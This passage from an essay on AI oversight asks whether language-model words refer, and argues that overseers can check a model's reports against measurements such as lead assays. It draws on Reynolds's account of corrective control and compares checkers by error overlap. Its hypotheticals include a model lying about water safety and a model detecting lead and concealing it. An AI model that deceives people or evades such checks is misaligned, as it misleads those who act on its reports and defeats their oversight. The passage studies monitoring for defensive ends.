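Asking the model for a definition may not supply one, because the model may use words in ways a dictionary wouldn't explain. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, a new word for single-sentence answers. They followed an approach from *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which adjusts only the new word's vector. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which doesn't ordinarily mean brief. Requests for "a lack answer" nevertheless cut the model's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They also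 cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

### What an overseer can check without settling reference

Cappelen and Dever have an imaginary engineer, Alfred, argue the opposing view. When an app assesses a photograph of a mole, Alfred doesn't care whether its output means "probably malignant". He only needs the app to be reliable, so that doctors who respond to its output operate on the right moles. A hammer, he argues, doesn't need a meaning either. Cappelen and Dever object that the app, unlike a hammer, is a tool for finding things out, but they admit that they haven't refuted him.

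Cappelen and Dever also ask what such a system is reliable *at*. Suppose programmers train a network to make a light blink when a camera sees a stop sign. Training shows only that the network responds to some property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. A few bits of colored tape, or changes too small for a person to see, can make such networks fail. Cappelen and Dever conclude that success on the training pictures is no reason to trust the light on new ones. They conjecture that an account of reliability good enough to deal with this problem would nearly be a theory of content.

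The warning about new pictures is sound, but a theory of content wouldn't remove the danger. Even if the light means "stop sign ahead", the same tape will still cause errors. The remedy is to test the light on signs with tape. In the same way, an overseer could run the laboratory's model on several hundred new samples and count how often its reports of "lead" match an assay. The overseer chooses what to compare the reports with, so nobody has to work out what they are about first. The bank can likewise count the defaults and add up the losses without deciding whether "yes" has changed its meaning.

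Such accuracy counts don't give Lucie the reason she asked for, which is why the bank rejected her in particular. Cappelen and Dever hold that she is entitled to a reason, and that reasons must have content. This is a good argument that content matters for explaining decisions, though they acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet give Lucie a way to get an explanation. The argument doesn't stop an overseer from checking whether a decision was right.

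Reference also does nothing to make a report true. A model could be wrong about every sample in the laboratory and still refer to lead each time, just as Luke can be wrong about Peano and still refer to him. It could also lie, since "the water is perfectly safe" deceives people only because they understand it as a claim about the water.

Evidence that post-training gave a model's words reference can also be evidence that its reports are accurate. If the training record shows that graders with an assay rewarded true answers about lead, the model probably became better at detecting lead. But the overseer can conclude this directly from the record. Adding that the model's state is therefore about lead doesn't make the report any more likely to be true.

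For ordinary words, the overseer can also check a report against what the words mean in the public language. Cappelen and Dever caution that it takes a controversial argument to show that a language model's output "Lucie is high risk" means that Lucie is high risk. The model might be using English words to express something that English can't. But even if "the sample contains lead" has some alien meaning in the laboratory's model, the overseer should still have the water tested for lead, because people will read the report as English and act on it. If the test finds no lead, they shouldn't replace their pipes, whatever the model meant.

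Cappelen and Dever also suggest a way to choose among theories of what an AI system's outputs mean: pick the theory on which the *interpreters* end up knowing the most. This would tie reference closely to checking, because an output's meaning would depend partly on what people can learn from it. But an overseer would then need some idea of what people can learn from the outputs before deciding what they mean.

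### What it takes to catch a fresh error

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds grants, for the sake of argument, that language models' states and words can have content and reference, but argues that we learn very little from this about catching their errors. For Reynolds, the relevant unit is the *arrangement*, which is the model together with any prompts, records, instruments, checkers and reviewers that can affect its output on a particular task. An output about the water is *answerable* to the water if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

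Answerability can be inherited or live. The laboratory's model learned from text by people who tested water, found mistakes and corrected them. If the effects of those corrections survived training, the model's output has inherited answerability, which Reynolds calls "derivative". A model trained on propaganda also inherits the results of corrections, but it lacks this answerability because the propagandists made those corrections to improve the text's effect on an audience. Answerability is live only if a new mismatch can affect the output now.

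Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". In one case, it comes from a calibrated assay with logs and reference standards. In the other, a model with no access to the sample writes it because such figures are typical of such reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases. But if someone replaces the sample with clean water, the assay will give a different result, while the model will write the same sentence.

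Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with a story that shows the same separation, though they use it to defend reference. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen think his words refer, because the people who write to him pass on words with the right history. Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but points out that Izzy can't see, measure or try anything. If he writes that a river is clean and someone then pollutes it, he can't correct his message until news of the pollution reaches his screen.

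Pepp thinks models may have contact with objects through their users, but such contact only partly helps people check a model's reports. Reynolds replies that a photograph provides a live view of the object, whereas a typed description passes on what the user perceived. If the technician misreads the label on the bottle and types in the mistake, the conversation may not reveal it.

An arrangement has *corrective control* over a kind of error if it can detect and repair new errors of that kind. Reynolds gives five features that this depends on:

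- *Target access*: differences in the thing itself reach the arrangement. The assay responds to how much lead is in the water.
- *Detectability*: the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard. Someone or something compares the assay result with the report.
- *Independence of the checking route*: the check doesn't just repeat the error. The assay doesn't rely on the peak that misled the model.
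- *Attribution*: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. "Bottle 14 contains no lead" is more useful than "something is wrong with this batch".
- *Effective uptake*: the arrangement can improve the output in time. Someone withdraws the report before the town replaces its pipes.

An arrangement needs at least a little of each feature, and the features have to form a connected path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the warnings, the first four features are present, but nothing gets corrected.

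The word "lead" can keep its reference when any of these features is lost. The laboratory can pour away the water, which ends target access. It can stop comparing reports with assays, or replace the assay with a second reading of the same printout. It can receive alerts that don't identify the bottle, or leave accurate alerts unread until the water has reached people's taps. None of this changes the history of the word or the training that shaped the model's internal states, so whichever account of reference is right, reference doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct the report.

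This also applies to the kinds of training that make the best case for reference. When a program scores a model's answers during training, all five features can be present, and the training process corrects the model's errors. But Reynolds points out that this correction lasts only while the program runs and covers only what the program checks. A model that learned to identify lead from assay results may be very accurate, but once training stops, its reports on new samples are no longer checked against an assay.

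Corrections in conversation have a similar limit, because they may last only until the conversation ends. Rhee observes that we judge whether other people refer to something by what they do in public, including how they distinguish cases and accept corrections. Evidence that a model refers to lead might therefore include evidence that it changes its answer when a chemist corrects it, which would be useful to an overseer.

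Reynolds's argument still requires correctness conditions. Effective uptake means moving an output closer to its target, and nobody can judge that without saying what the target is, so Reynolds has the investigator declare it in advance. That is easy for "the sample contains lead", but it may be the hardest part of the job for an internal state or a coined term, and the case for reference remains strongest there.

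### Why two equally accurate checkers can differ

A checker's accuracy doesn't show whether its check is independent, so independence is easy to overlook. In an invented example, the laboratory's model makes 1,000 reports about whether samples contain lead, and 100 of the reports are wrong. Two checkers each pass or flag every report, and each makes the right decision 90% of the time.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
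|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong reports passed | 80 | 10 |
| True reports flagged | 20 | 90 |
| True reports passed | 880 | 810 |
| Right decisions | 900 | 900 |

Checker A catches 20 errors and Checker B catches 90. Without a checker, 10% of the reports are wrong. Of the 960 reports that Checker A passes, 80 are wrong, or about 8%. Of the 820 that Checker B passes, 10 are wrong, or about 1%. The laboratory has to investigate every flagged report, and Checker B flags 180 compared with Checker A's 40. But half of each checker's flags are correct, so with either one the laboratory investigates two reports for every error it finds. A checker that passed every report would also be right 90% of the time, but it would find no errors.

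Reynolds measures independence by *conditional error overlap*, the share of the model's errors that the checker repeats. It is 80% for Checker A and 10% for Checker B. Checker B misjudges about a tenth of the wrong reports and a tenth of the true ones, as we would expect if its mistakes were independent of the model's. A checker that flagged every report would have an overlap of zero, so Reynolds also considers how often the checker interferes with correct outputs.

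These numbers don't depend on reference. Checker B would catch 70 more errors than Checker A even if "lead" referred to lead for the model and both checkers, or for none of them. The training history could still matter, because if Checker A learned from the same graders as the model, and those graders trusted the peak, the two would tend to be wrong about the same samples.

A checker's independence is hard to judge from its origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models share a developer or a base architecture. The correlation was also stronger among the more accurate models, so a more accurate checker isn't necessarily more independent. Asking the same model again looks especially unpromising. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely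 to accept an error if they had made it themselves, even though they judged it in a fresh conversation without knowing its source.

Using a model from another developer may not prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both misjudged 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes made less similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that their errors were also correlated.

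Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three leading models checked whether work met written requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These studies used different tasks and measures of overlap, so none of them gives a general rule. An overseer who wants a second model to check the first should measure their overlap on water reports, using samples with known assay results.

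### How Reynolds proposes to test the account

Reynolds's claim that reference doesn't guarantee correction is conceptual, and cases like Izzy's are enough to support it. Reynolds also claims that the five features and the different routes help *predict* which errors an arrangement will make. This second claim is empirical, and so far Reynolds has only proposed tests of it. A supplement tries the proposed analysis on simulated data, but as Reynolds says, this can't show that the account is true of real systems.

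The main proposal is to test a model on two sets of medical questions. The first could be answered from guidelines or institutional records, while the second would need a current measurement or observation of a particular patient. Researchers would give the model access to records, a measuring tool, both or neither. Reynolds predicts that records will mostly help with the first set and the tool with the second. In the laboratory, access to a database should help the model report the legal limit for lead but shouldn't help much in determining how much lead is in a new bottle. If records alone improved both sets of answers about equally, this would count against the distinction between the two routes.

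Reynolds acknowledges that a simpler theory also predicts this result. On that theory, a model does better when it has more of the information relevant to the task, and records and measurements are just different information. The harder test is to write down both theories beforehand and see which better predicts how well a model does with new combinations of tools and tasks, without reclassifying anything after the results come in.

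A second proposal compares two checkers with the same information, accuracy and rules for revising an answer. One would come from the same lineage as the model, and researchers would train and calibrate the other separately. Reynolds predicts that the checker with less conditional error overlap will be more useful. Once researchers have measured the overlap, this prediction follows almost by arithmetic, as the invented example shows. It would be more informative to learn whether separate training reliably reduces the overlap, and whether the arrangement then makes good use of the extra errors it catches.

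A third proposal is to give a model either a frozen copy of a record or live access to it, and to update the record in only some of the trials. The update should change the model's answer only when the model has live access.

According to Reynolds, a predicted difference that doesn't appear counts against the particular distinction, provided researchers have confirmed that the relevant route was working and reached the output in time. Repeated failures across tests specified in advance "would defeat the full decomposition". The account also loses its claim to predict performance if a simpler theory, fixed beforehand, does as well on new cases. It could still serve as a list of things to look for, but an overseer would have less reason to use it to choose a new tool or checker.

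### What an overseer should do

When a report uses an ordinary word such as "lead", the overseer should give the word its public meaning and test the water. If testing every bottle costs too much, the overseer can test a random selection to estimate how often the reports are right. The selection must include bottles the model called clean, or the overseer won't find lead that the model missed. The laboratory also needs a reliable record of which bottle each report is about, so that it tests the right one, and someone must have the authority to withdraw a report that fails. The training record can still help the overseer choose which bottles to test. If it shows that graders relied on the printout, the overseer should test more bottles for which the peak is likely to be misleading.

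The label "lead" on an internal state is only a hypothesis. The overseer should test it on samples that have lead without the peak, samples that have the peak without lead, and samples of similar metals. Anyone who offers an English description of the state should also show what a model would have written without access to the state. An overseer who wants just an alarm needs to know only how often the state is active with and without lead under the conditions in which the laboratory will use it, and should measure this again whenever the developer updates the model. Claiming that the model detected lead and concealed it is more serious. A state that merely tracks the peak can't support that claim, so the overseer also needs evidence about what the state represents, including why training kept it.

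When a model coins a term, the overseer should ask for a definition in existing words, and for samples that the term does and doesn't fit. Someone else should then use the definition to sort new samples without seeing the model's answers. If their labels match the model's, people can apply the term without the model and can begin to catch its mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues test a model's explanation of a new word by replacing the word with the explanation and checking whether the model behaves the same way. For Residue Q, this would show whether the model treats the term and its definition alike, but not whether either fits anything in the water. If nobody can produce a usable definition, the overseer can still check whether the samples the model labels "Residue Q" correlate with something measurable, such as corroded pipes or illness. A correlation could justify inspecting the pipes when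 the label appears, but not publicly announcing that the water contains a new substance.
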